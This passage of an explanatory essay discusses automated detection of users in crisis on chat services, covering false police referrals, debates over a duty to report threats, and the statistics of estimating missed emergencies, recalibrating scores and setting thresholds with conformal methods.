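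A useful report would give the number of cases at each step, from automated flags to police referrals, and what the police found. It should also give the number of cases that reviewers investigated closely but did not refer, because the next case like Tumbler Ridge is most likely to be among them.

### False and disputed alarms

One of the two news stories that OpenAI cited as evidence of success concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil. The man allegedly used ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, says his arrest prevented potential harm.

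It is not yet clear whether the threat was real. According to Rijo, the man spent 54 days in detention before his release on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life, but if the threat was not real, the man lost almost two months of freedom, which is far worse than the police visit in the chat service's calculation. A platform can't control what the authorities do with a referral, so it should base its estimate of the harm on the outcomes of earlier referrals. It should also send both sides of the conversation, since a message can mean something different when it answers a question from the chatbot.

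Schools have more experience with false alarms. Many US districts use software that scans what students write on school accounts. In 2025, the Associated Press examined records from Lawrence, Kansas, where a program called Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues, including over 200 false alarms from homework. The resulting precision of about one in three isn't comparable to the chat detector's 8%, because many of the alerts that officials took seriously were probably not emergencies.

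A precision of one in three is quite acceptable if a counselor reads the essay and speaks privately with the student, but much less acceptable if the next step involves the police. The AP also described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whom police arrested after the software flagged a joke she had made in an online chat. Her mother said the girl was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, which can harm borderline patients.

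Human review protects people from false alarms only if everyone who might act on an alert waits for the result. In October 2025, an AI system that scans security camera footage for guns flagged a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, who had been holding a bag of chips. The school district's security staff reviewed the images and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not realize this and contacted the school's police officer, who called for help. Armed officers handcuffed the 16-year-old, searched him and found no weapon.

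The reviewers made the right decision, but the unconfirmed alert should not have reached someone who could set off a police response. When an alert needs confirmation, only the reviewers should see it until they have finished. For a suspected gun, a school may reasonably decide to warn several people at once because a delay could be deadly. It should then make sure that any cancellation reaches all of them and that anyone who calls the police tells them whether a person has seen a weapon.

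### Whether companies should have to report threats

After Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for national rules on when AI companies should contact the police. Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, said he expected OpenAI to make changes and that the government would regulate if it didn't.

One argument for a legal duty is that a chatbot company may be the only one to know about a threat. Without one, companies set their own thresholds in private, and two of them could treat the same message differently. Similar duties already exist. Since the 1976 *Tarasoff* ruling, therapists in California have had to take reasonable steps to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's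 life or safety.

The comparison with therapists has limits. A therapist knows the patient, can ask questions and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week. An AI company judges strangers from text, and it has so many users that even a tiny error rate affects many people.

The law professor Michael Geist, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, opposes a broad duty to report. He argues that requiring companies to monitor what users write and report anything suspicious would increase surveillance, and that low standards could expose users to police investigations or worse. The same rule could spread to email, text messages and stored documents. Geist accepts that in hindsight a report would have been better than a ban, but thinks people should judge OpenAI by its process and whether the company followed it. He wants companies to publish their standards for contacting the police and release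 yearly totals. If the standards turn out to be too strict, he thinks governments should help develop uniform ones.

A duty to report could also make detection harder. If fear of the police led one in five users in danger to hide it, the chat service's two-step system would send 153 fewer correct notices to contacts each week. Nobody knows how large this effect would be. It would probably be smaller if the duty covered only threats to other people, because most users who are thinking about suicide would then have no reason to fear being reported.

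A narrow duty to report seems easier to defend than either a broad one or none. It would apply only after a trained person had reviewed the case and found a serious threat to someone else. Companies would have to publish the criteria and the outcomes, as Geist suggests. But in the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI already had a policy of reporting imminent and credible threats, and its reviewers decided that the case did not qualify. A law with the same wording could have produced the same decision.

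### Who pays for each error

Companies respond to the harms they have to pay for, and most of the pressure on chatbot companies so far concerns emergencies they missed or made worse. NBC Palm Springs reports that families of victims of the British Columbia shooting have sued OpenAI, and that other families allege ChatGPT contributed to harming their children. OpenAI disputes the claims about children. By contrast, a person who gets an unnecessary visit from the police may never learn that a chatbot company asked for it, and may find it hard to prove that the visit harmed them.

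This imbalance can change the threshold a lot. Suppose the company behind the chat service bears all the harm from every miss but only a tenth of the harm from every mistaken police visit. For the company, the ratio is then 40 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, and the threshold that minimizes its own losses is 2.4% instead of 20%. Without human review, it would send officers in response to at least 3,890 conversations a week instead of 890.

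Companies also have reasons to refer fewer cases. Users may leave a service that reports them, privacy laws restrict what companies can share, and reviewing cases is expensive. In June 2025, for these or other reasons, OpenAI's threshold was high enough that it did not refer the Tumbler Ridge account. So it isn't clear that liability has pushed companies to make too many referrals overall. This is more likely to happen after a disaster, when the news covers the missed case but not the people affected by false alarms.

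California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires a milder action. Operators of companion chatbots must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referring users who express them to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many such referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law doesn't penalize unnecessary referrals, which is reasonable because showing someone a helpline number does little harm. A law that treated police referrals the same way would encourage companies to call the police whenever they were in doubt.

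Lawmakers could reduce that incentive by protecting a company from liability for a miss if it followed a published and tested procedure. In return, people should be able to find out that a company reported them, once telling them no longer endangers anyone, and to seek compensation if the company was careless. OpenAI already lets users appeal a ban, and someone detained for weeks because of a mistaken report has a stronger claim to a hearing than someone who lost an account.

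## Estimating missed emergencies from few reviewed cases

The chat service's reviewers read the 10,890 conversations that the detector flags each week, so the operators soon learn how many were false alarms. Nobody reads the other 989,110. The running example assumes that 100 of them are emergencies, but a real operator would not know that number and could not calculate sensitivity without it. The detector would seem to have caught every emergency if the operator counted only those found in the reviewed conversations.

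### Verification bias

Medical researchers have long had the same problem. Doctors usually offer biopsies only to people with abnormal screening results, so they rarely learn which normal results were wrong. Statisticians call the resulting error verification bias, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a widely used correction for it in 1983.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and doctors biopsy 75 of these and find cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, doctors biopsy 40 and find cancer in five. Among the patients who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors biopsy only one in ten patients with normal scans, so this figure leaves out most of the cancers the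 scan probably missed. The Begg-Greenes correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, cancer is as common in those without a biopsy as in those with one. It estimates 67 cancers with abnormal scans and 50 with normal ones, a sensitivity of 57%.

The correction works only if nothing except the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors chose the 40 patients because they had worrying symptoms, cancer was probably more common among them than among the other 360.

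The correction also needs a reasonable number of misses. If the doctors had found one cancer among the 40 instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 87%, and if they had found none, it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% after finding no misses. A single miss would have reduced the figure to 70%. Good detectors leave few misses to find, so the correction is least reliable for them.

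### Selective labels

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named the wider problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant, so the records can't show how jailed defendants would have behaved. Their method, contraction, uses differences between judges. It starts with the defendants whom lenient judges released and lets an algorithm detain more of them until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. It then compares how many of the remaining defendants fail to appear with how many of the stricter judge's released defendants do.

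Contraction can test a policy that releases fewer people than the lenient judges did, but not one that releases more. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same limit in lending. If an AI system would refuse a loan that an officer approved, the lender can check whether the borrower repaid, but if the system would approve a loan that the officer refused, there is no repayment to check. Researchers can then only calculate a range for the system's performance, by assuming first that all of these borrowers would have defaulted and then that none would have.

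The chat service is in the same position. From reviews of flagged conversations, its operators can learn what would happen if the threshold were higher, because they can ignore the lower-scoring flags and count again. They can learn almost nothing about a lower threshold. If a lower threshold would add 20,000 flags and nobody has read any of those conversations, the operators can't rule out any number of emergencies from zero to 20,000 using the data alone.

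Giving extra weight to the rare cases that people checked may not help. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard methods of this kind often fail even when no hidden information affected the decisions. In the chat service, conversations below the threshold are never reviewed, so there are no checked cases from that group to weight.

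Retraining can make the gap permanent. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a cycle in which an organization publishes a model, people respond to it, and the organization sees the true outcome only for cases that score above a threshold. If the chat service retrained its detector only on reviewed flags, the kinds of emergencies that the detector had always missed would never enter the training data.

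A heart study shows how badly models trained only on examined cases can perform on the rest. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three AI models on electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from emergency patients whose arteries doctors had examined with a catheter. Among such patients, the models were fairly good at predicting who would need a stent or bypass, with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77. Among untested patients, their AUC for serious cardiac events in the next 30 days was 0.38 to 0.48, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

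The likely reason is that doctors test a patient with a normal ECG only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. A normal ECG can therefore go with a high risk of disease among tested patients, and the models learned this pattern even though it doesn't hold among untested patients. The models were evaluated on different outcomes in the two groups, which could explain some of the drop. But models trained only on types of heart attack that tend to show on an ECG reached an AUC of about 0.7 among the same untested patients.

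If the chat service's reviewers opened unflagged conversations only after a relative complained, many of the conversations they reviewed would look harmless but involve real emergencies. A detector trained on them might learn that harmless-looking messages are dangerous. The operators should keep such cases out of any sample meant to represent unflagged conversations in general.

### What a random sample can rule out

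The simplest remedy is to read a random sample of unflagged conversations. If the service's reviewers read 1,000 of them, there is a 90% chance they will find none of the 100 misses.

An investigator who finds no events in n cases can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 3/n. This is because, if an event has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit this "rule of three" to the statistician James Hanley and recommend it to surgeons who report that an operation has had no complications.

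With 1,000 reviews, the upper limit on missed emergencies is 0.3% of unflagged conversations, or about 2,970 of 989,110. The detector caught 900 emergencies, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from 23% to 100%. Reviewing more conversations narrows this range slowly.

| Random reviews, with no emergency found | Most misses there could be | Lowest possible sensitivity | Chance of finding none if there are 100 misses |
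|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,970 | 23% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 590 | 60% | 60% |
| 14,800 | 200 | 82% | 22% |
| 29,700 | 100 | 90% | 5% |

To rule out there being more than 200 misses, reviewers would have to read about 14,800 conversations and find no emergencies. At ten minutes each, that would take 62 people a week, compared with 45 people for all the flagged conversations. Because there are actually 100 misses, the reviewers would probably find at least one. Finding just one would raise the upper limit from 200 to about 320.

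A precise estimate takes far more work. Wei, Zufall and Jia suggest in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* that a platform reporting how much harmful content it has missed should aim to be within 20% of the true rate. To meet that standard with a random sample, the chat service would have to read almost half of its unflagged conversations.

Wei and colleagues want regulators to ask for sensitivity anyway, because the European law requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation without defining it. A simple keyword filter they built caught only 33% of toxic comments but was nearly 95% accurate overall.

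### Sampling by score

Emergencies are more common among conversations that score just below the threshold than among those that score near zero, so reviewers will find more of them if they read a larger share of the conversations just below the threshold. To keep this uneven sampling from biasing the estimate, the operators weight each reviewed conversation by the inverse of its chance of review. If reviewers read one in ten conversations in a score band, each emergency they find there counts as ten.

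Suppose the near-miss band holds 20,000 conversations, including 70 missed emergencies, and the other 30 missed emergencies are deep misses among 969,110 lower-scoring conversations. Reviewers read 2,000 conversations from each group.

| | Near-miss band | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 20,000 | 969,110 |
| Actual misses | 70 | 30 |
| Conversations reviewed | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Weight of each one reviewed | 10 | 485 |
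| Emergencies the reviewers will probably find | About 7 | 0 |
| Estimated misses | 70 | 0 |
| Plausible range | 28 to 144 | 0 to 1,450 |

The operators have a useful estimate of near misses, which they need when considering a slightly lower threshold, but they still know almost nothing about deep misses. The two upper limits add up to almost 1,600 missed emergencies, so the detector's sensitivity could be as low as 36%. A plain random sample of 4,000 conversations with no emergency in it would give a smaller upper limit on the total, about 740, but would include only about 80 conversations from the near-miss band.

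The large weight on low-scoring conversations also makes the weekly estimate unstable. Reviewers would find a deep miss in about one week in 17, and each one would raise that week's estimate by 485. Combining a year of reviews makes the estimate more stable. Reviewers would read 104,000 low-scoring conversations and find about three deep misses, which gives an estimate of 28 deep misses a week, with a plausible range of 6 to 82. This works only if the detector and the way users write stay much the same all year.

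Pinterest uses weighted sampling every day to estimate how often people see content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain that an item's chance of selection depends on its views and on a risk score from the company's safety models. Even items with very low scores have at least a small chance of selection, and the score never counts as evidence that an item broke a rule. If the scores become less accurate, the estimate usually becomes less precise but not biased.

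How much weighted sampling saves depends on the scores. In tests by Wei and colleagues, the best score-based method needed about half as many labels as random sampling. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) describes a method that divides cases into groups, then favors the likeliest errors within each group. On a set of handwritten digits, this was about nine times as efficient as random sampling. On a breast cancer dataset, choosing cases by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding the groups made it 1.65 times as efficient. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro warn that the method can fail when the scores predict errors poorly.

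Scores are a poor guide to deep misses, the emergencies to which the model gave very low scores. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested several sampling methods on 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. Their model had given 39 of the frauds less than a 1% probability of being fraudulent. When they used the model to guide which 2.5% of transactions to label, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true fraud rate only 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the method. With uniform random sampling, the intervals contained it 92% of the time. They suspect that many of the guided samples included too few of those 39 frauds, which made the estimate too low and the interval too narrow.

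The chat service could easily make a similar error. If its reviewers find no deep misses, the usual margin-of-error formula will put their number at exactly zero. The operators should instead use the rule of three for that group and report the result separately.

### When the reviewers are wrong

All of these calculations assume that reviewers label every conversation correctly. Misses make up only about 0.01% of unflagged conversations, so even a small error rate would produce mistaken labels that outnumber the real misses. If reviewers wrongly label 1% of ordinary conversations as emergencies, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about one real miss and 100 mistaken ones. The operators would estimate about 10,000 misses a week instead of 100, and the detector's sensitivity would seem to be 8% instead of 90%.

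Overlooking real emergencies distorts the estimate much less. If reviewers overlooked 15% of the missed emergencies they read, the estimate would be only 15% too low. Dobi and colleagues therefore concentrate on reducing false positives in the AI model that labels Pinterest's samples. They calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it reports will be mistakes. OpenAI's estimate that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thinking is low enough for such errors to matter. A labeling system that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 2,000 would produce that figure even if no user had such thoughts.

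A standard correction, the Rogan-Gladen formula, adjusts for known error rates:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (reviewers' sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Correcting a measured rate of 1.01% for a false-positive rate of 1%, with perfect sensitivity, gives the right answer of about 0.01%. But the operators would need to know the false-positive rate very precisely. If they thought it was 0.9%, they would estimate about 1,100 misses, and if they thought it was 1.1%, their estimate would be negative.

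Preventing the errors is better. The chat service's specification already calls for two clinicians, with a third to settle disagreements. If each mislabels about 1% of ordinary conversations as emergencies and their mistakes are independent, the final label is wrong for about 0.03% of those conversations. That rate is low enough for the near-miss band, where 2,000 reviews would produce about seven real emergencies and less than one false one. It is too high for deep misses, because a year's sample of 104,000 low-scoring conversations would produce about 31 false emergencies and three real ones.

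For those, the operators could count an emergency only if all three clinicians agree. This would remove nearly all independent mistakes, but if each clinician recognizes 85% of real emergencies, all three would agree on only 61% of them, so the operators would have to adjust the estimate upward.

Clinicians' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, however, because the same ambiguous conversations will mislead several of them. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, which suggests how common ambiguity can be. If every case had a right answer, acceptable and unacceptable replies were equally easy to judge, and the clinicians erred independently, each would have been wrong 13% to 18% of the time. Those conversations were difficult, though. Most unflagged ones are easy to label, so the errors will come mainly from the few hard ones, such as dark jokes and fiction.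 If the clinicians discussed these together, they would probably find out whether they disagree about the facts or about the definition. Reviewers' standards can also shift over time, which would look like a change in the number of misses.

### Looking for deep misses in other ways

Because random reviews find so few deep misses, operators also need evidence that doesn't depend on the detector's score.

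Records of what happened later can reveal misses that no reviewer saw. Schubert and colleagues used 30-day cardiac events, but acknowledged that many missed heart problems cause no such event and that some events have other causes. Outcome records would be weaker for a chat service, which usually can't link its users to hospital or death records. Even linked records would show few of the misses, because most people in a crisis do not attempt suicide. If one in ten would, as in the earlier example, 100 misses would lead to about ten attempts, and only some of those people would reach a hospital.

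Judging flagged cases by expert review and unflagged ones by later outcomes creates another bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when researchers check positive results with a better test than negative ones, both sensitivity and specificity look too high. For example, a missed crisis that passed without an attempt would count as a correct decision not to flag.

Reports from users and families can prove that a particular miss happened, and they may describe a kind of emergency the operators had not thought of. They can't show how common such misses are, because a person in crisis is unlikely to report that the service failed to notice, and relatives may never see the conversation. At Pinterest, the number of confirmed user reports was only weakly correlated with how often people saw harmful content. A fall in reports might mean fewer misses or fewer people reporting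 them.

A second detector could search the unflagged conversations for missed emergencies. If its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, operators could also use it to estimate the first detector's sensitivity. Suppose the first detector flags 900 of a week's 1,000 emergencies, and the second catches 800, all of which reviewers confirm. If the first had flagged 720 of those 800, operators would correctly estimate its sensitivity at 90%. But if the two detectors tend to miss the same emergencies, the first might have flagged 790 of the 800. Operators would then estimate its sensitivity at about 99% and its misses at about 11 instead of 100.

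AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33% if they had guessed. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was also less accurate than the best single model (84.3% against 90.5%).

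Exam questions differ greatly from crisis detection, but these results make it unsafe to assume that a second detector's errors are independent of the first's. A second detector can still help reviewers find missed emergencies. For 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so reading the conversations on which detectors disagree may reveal misses that a random sample would not. The number of misses reviewers confirm this way is only a minimum for the total.

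Operators can also write test cases and run them through the detector. Nobody has to read a private conversation, and the operators know the right answer in advance. Test cases are good for checking suspected weaknesses, such as slang, a less common language or a hint spread over several messages. They can't measure sensitivity in real use, because nobody knows what share of real emergencies resembles them. OpenAI deliberately chooses difficult cases for its tests and says the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic." Operators can also slip test cases into the reviewers' queue to see how often reviewers overlook an emergency.

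### Correcting machine labels with a human sample

An AI model could read every unflagged conversation, which people could not, but its labels would contain errors. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes how to combine such labels with a small sample labeled by people and still get a valid confidence interval. In its simplest form, the method takes the model's average label over all cases and adds the average difference, human label minus model label, in the sample. If the model reports too many emergencies, the operators use the sample to estimate the excess and subtract it. The resulting estimate is correct on average, however biased the model is.

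The corrected estimate is right on average but can be imprecise. Suppose the AI model labels 1,580 unflagged conversations as emergencies, including 80 of the 100 real misses, and people review a random 5,000 of all the unflagged conversations. The correction would depend on the seven or eight false positives likely to be in that sample, each of which changes the estimate by about 200. The margin of error would be about 1,080 misses in either direction, compared with 275 if the operators ignored the model's labels.

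*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version of the formula that puts less weight on the machine labels when they are unreliable. With the best weight, the machine labels would reduce the variance of the estimate by only 4% in this example. The method is much more useful for common events, or when the machine makes few errors relative to the number of real cases.

The operators would learn more if people read all 1,580 conversations that the second model labeled as emergencies. Seven reviewers could do this in a week and would find the 80 misses among them. The other 20 misses would be among the more than 987,000 conversations that neither the detector nor the second model flagged, and the operators would need to review a random sample of those to put an upper limit on the number missed.

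### The privacy cost

Nearly all the unflagged conversations that reviewers read come from people who are in no danger. In the earlier calculation, reading one private conversation did 0.1 units of harm, and a correct notice to a friend did 19 units of good. Reading 4,000 unflagged conversations a week would therefore do 400 units of harm, which would offset the good done by about 21 correct notices. That harm is about 3% of the net benefit of notifying contacts after human review, so the reading could be worthwhile if it leads to a better threshold or detector. Reading 14,800 would offset the good done by about 78 correct notices, which is harder to justify every week.

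The operators can reduce the intrusion by removing identifying details, limiting who can read the sample and deleting it once they have recorded the labels. They need a way to restore a user's identity if a reviewer finds someone in current danger, since it would be wrong to record the case and do nothing. They should also tell users that people may read a small random sample of conversations. Asking for volunteers would respect privacy more, but people who hide their distress might be the least likely to agree, and the sample would then leave out many of the emergencies the detector is most likely to miss.

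## Deciding when to move the threshold

Suppose the chat service's reviewers read the same number of unflagged conversations each month, and find 4 missed emergencies one month and 9 the next. The operators could lower the threshold, correct the detector's scores, retrain the detector or change nothing. They can't choose based on the number of misses alone, because the rise could be due to chance or to any of several faults.

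### Which remedy fits which problem

Recalibration is the right remedy when the detector still ranks conversations well but its scores no longer match real probabilities. Suppose 1,000 of a week's flags score between 4% and 6%. About 50 should be real emergencies, but reviewers find only 25. Chance alone would produce a count that low in fewer than one week in 1,000. If the odds of an emergency have halved at every score, the operators can correct all the scores by halving the odds each one implies.

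The usual correction is:

log-odds of an emergency = a + b × log-odds according to the detector

The intercept, a, moves all the scores up or down together, and the slope, b, spreads them out or pulls them closer. A calibrated detector needs no correction, so a is 0 and b is 1. *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* points out that this correction leaves the cases in the same order, so it can't make a detector better at telling emergencies from other cases.

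In the example, a is about −0.7. A raw score of 9.7% now means a real probability of 5%, and a raw score of 34% means 20%. Once the operators correct the scores, they can keep the thresholds of 5% for notices and 20% for the police. If they instead raised the notice threshold to 9.7% but left the police threshold at 20%, the service would keep sending officers at real probabilities as low as 11%.

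The threshold itself should move when costs or staffing change. If a trial found that notifying a friend does half as much good as the operators assumed, the cost ratio would fall from 19 to 9.5 and the threshold would rise from 5% to 9.5%. That is almost the same number as before, but the police threshold should now stay at a raw score of 20%, because nothing is wrong with the scores.

Neither remedy helps if the detector no longer recognizes some emergencies. If users adopt new slang for suicide, those conversations may score close to zero, along with hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones. Any threshold low enough to catch them would flag nearly everyone. The operators have to retrain the detector on examples of the slang.

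A threshold set on old data can produce too many recalls when the system is used on new patients. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report a silent trial of Google's breast screening AI in London, with a threshold set using mammograms from about 2016. When they ran the system on new patients in 2023, it flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AUC was still 0.98, so the AI still ranked cases well, and after two weeks they raised the threshold. The AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They aimed to stay within two percentage points of the first reader, who recalled 4.7% at both services in that period, so only one service came close.

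Changing the threshold was enough because the system had only one action to take. Kelly and colleagues expect this to work for moderate drift, but think large changes in how the machines produce images may require retraining. They had to rely on recall rates because they did not yet know who had cancer. This is risky without a comparison, since alarms also rise when there are more real cases. The human readers' much lower recall rates made a rise in real cases an unlikely explanation.

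*PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, advises developers to find the cause of a decline before choosing a remedy. For the chat service, that could mean checking whether an app update changed the text that reaches the detector. If it did, fixing that fault would be better than any of the three remedies.

### How many labelled cases each remedy needs

| Pattern in the review data | Remedy | New labelled emergencies needed |
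|---|---|---|
| The odds are wrong by the same factor at every score | Correct the intercept | About 60 can be enough to help, and about 320 to measure the error well |
| High scores are too high and low scores too low | Correct the intercept and slope | About 400 to measure the slope well |
| Scores match outcomes, but costs or staffing have changed | Move the threshold | None |
| Emergencies are mixed in with ordinary cases at low scores | Retrain the detector | Several hundred at the very least |

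The larger figures for recalibration come from *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025). Its example is a model that predicts deterioration in COVID-19 patients, 43% of whom deteriorated. Measuring the ratio of actual to predicted cases to within about 11% required 182 deteriorations, and measuring the slope to within 0.15 required 408. For very rare emergencies, the formula for the ratio gives about 320 instead of 182. Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points would require about 140 emergencies.

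About 900 of the chat service's flags each week are real emergencies, so it can check its scores above the 1% review threshold almost continuously. It has very few labels below 1%, where any missed emergencies would be.

In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) tested what happens when labels are scarce. They used a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant and updated it every quarter, with about 60 deaths each time. Correcting only the intercept improved calibration and kept the AUC at about 0.60. Re-estimating all 15 of the model's parameters reduced the AUC to 0.57, and the new predictions were so extreme that the slope needed to correct them was 0.02. Re-estimation did much better with eight quarters of data, or roughly 480 deaths, but still ranked patients no better than the original model.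 A modern detector has far more than 15 parameters, though its developers usually adjust an existing model rather than starting again.

A statistical procedure can determine how large an update to make. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction* applied one, called closed testing, to heart valve patients. It compares four options: no change, a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, and a full revision. It selects a full revision only if the evidence for it is strong enough. In the lung transplant data, closed testing made half as many updates as the fixed schedule. But with one quarter of data at a time, it selected a full revision five times and did worse than simple recalibration.

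### How noise passes for change

The rise from 4 misses to 9 may be due to chance, even though the number more than doubled. If nothing has changed, each of the 13 misses was equally likely to fall in either month, like 13 tosses of a coin, and the chance that nine or more fall in the second month is 13%. The split would have to be 3 and 10 for the corresponding chance to drop below 5%. If reviewers had read twice as many conversations in the second month, 9 misses would be about what the operators should expect.

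Measures of ranking are noisy too. In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) studied a model that predicts which US homeowners will repay their mortgages early. Its AUC rose and fell from month to month. Xu kept the relationship between score and early repayment fixed and redrew at random which loans were repaid early. This reproduced 78% of the variance in monthly AUC (plausible range 57% to 100%). A team that retrained the model whenever its AUC dipped would mostly have been reacting to chance and to changes in the mix of loans.

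### Guarantees from a small sample

Operators can set a threshold from a few dozen labelled emergencies and still make a precise claim about how many it will miss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a simple rule for this. A threshold is acceptable if:

(emergencies missed in the sample + 1) / (emergencies in the sample + 1) ≤ limit on the miss rate

With 40 emergencies and a limit of 10%, the threshold may miss at most three, because three misses give 4/41, or 9.8%, and four give 5/41, or 12.2%. With eight or fewer emergencies, no threshold can pass, because even zero misses give at least 1/9, or 11%.

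The added 1 counts the next emergency as a miss, to be safe. If the next emergency comes from the same source as the other 40, its score is equally likely to take any of the 41 places in the ranking. A threshold set at the fourth-lowest of the 40 scores will miss the next emergency only if its score is in one of the bottom four places.

The guarantee is an average over all the samples the operators could have drawn, so a threshold set from any one sample can have a miss rate above the limit. With 40 emergencies and three misses, there is a 42% chance that the threshold's true miss rate is above 10%, and a 13% chance it is above 15%. Results vary less with larger samples. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 images to set a threshold for outlining growths in the gut, with a 10% limit on the share of each growth that the system missed. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average share missed was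 9.9%, and most results were within about one percentage point of that.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a stricter method for operators who want more confidence in one particular threshold. The operator starts by assuming that each candidate threshold misses too many emergencies, and accepts one only if the sample makes that assumption implausible. The table compares what the two methods need for a 10% limit, using an exact binomial test and 95% confidence for the stricter one.

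| Emergencies missed in the sample | Sample needed to limit the expected miss rate | Sample needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 29 |
| 1 | 19 | 46 |
| 2 | 29 | 61 |
| 3 | 39 | 76 |

Three misses in 40 satisfy conformal risk control, but the true miss rate could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence. To pass the stricter test with 40 emergencies, a threshold must not miss any of them, so it would have to be at or below the lowest of the 40 scores. That could add many false alarms.

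The more thresholds operators test, the more likely a bad one is to pass by chance. A standard correction for 20 candidates would raise the minimum sample from 29 emergencies to 57. *Learn then Test* avoids this increase by fixing the order of the tests in advance. The operators start with the lowest threshold, which misses the fewest emergencies, and try higher ones until one fails. They can then use any threshold that passed. The method can also test a limit on false alarms. If no threshold passes both tests, it returns none, and the operators need a better detector, more evidence or different limits.

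### What the guarantees assume

Both methods assume the sampled emergencies are representative of future ones. If the chat service took its 40 emergencies only from flagged conversations, the sample would contain no misses, and the current threshold would pass under either method no matter how many emergencies it was missing.

A random sample of all conversations would be representative, but the service would have to read about 40,000 to find 40 emergencies. Three reviewers could do that in a year, but the sample would be useful only if the detector and users' behavior didn't change much during that time. The reviewers would also have to label almost perfectly, because mistaking 0.03% of ordinary conversations for emergencies would add 12 false ones to the 40 real ones. The simple formula doesn't work for the weighted samples that the service uses to estimate misses, because one emergency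 in them can represent hundreds.

Conformal risk control also assumes that moving the threshold in one direction can only reduce the error rate. This is true of the miss rate but not of precision, which can rise or fall as the threshold falls. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the method can still work for measures like precision if the sample is large relative to the number of thresholds compared.

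Other recent research deals with missing labels. In *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), the system learns the true answer only when its prediction included it, much as the chat service can confirm the emergencies it flags but not the ones it misses. The method adjusts the threshold after each case and aims to control the long-run miss rate even if an opponent chooses the cases. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) considers a harder problem, in which the system learns nothing unless it gives up a prediction to request the label. Learning is slow under these conditions, and halving the average gap between the system's results and those of the best fixed threshold takes about eight times as many cases.

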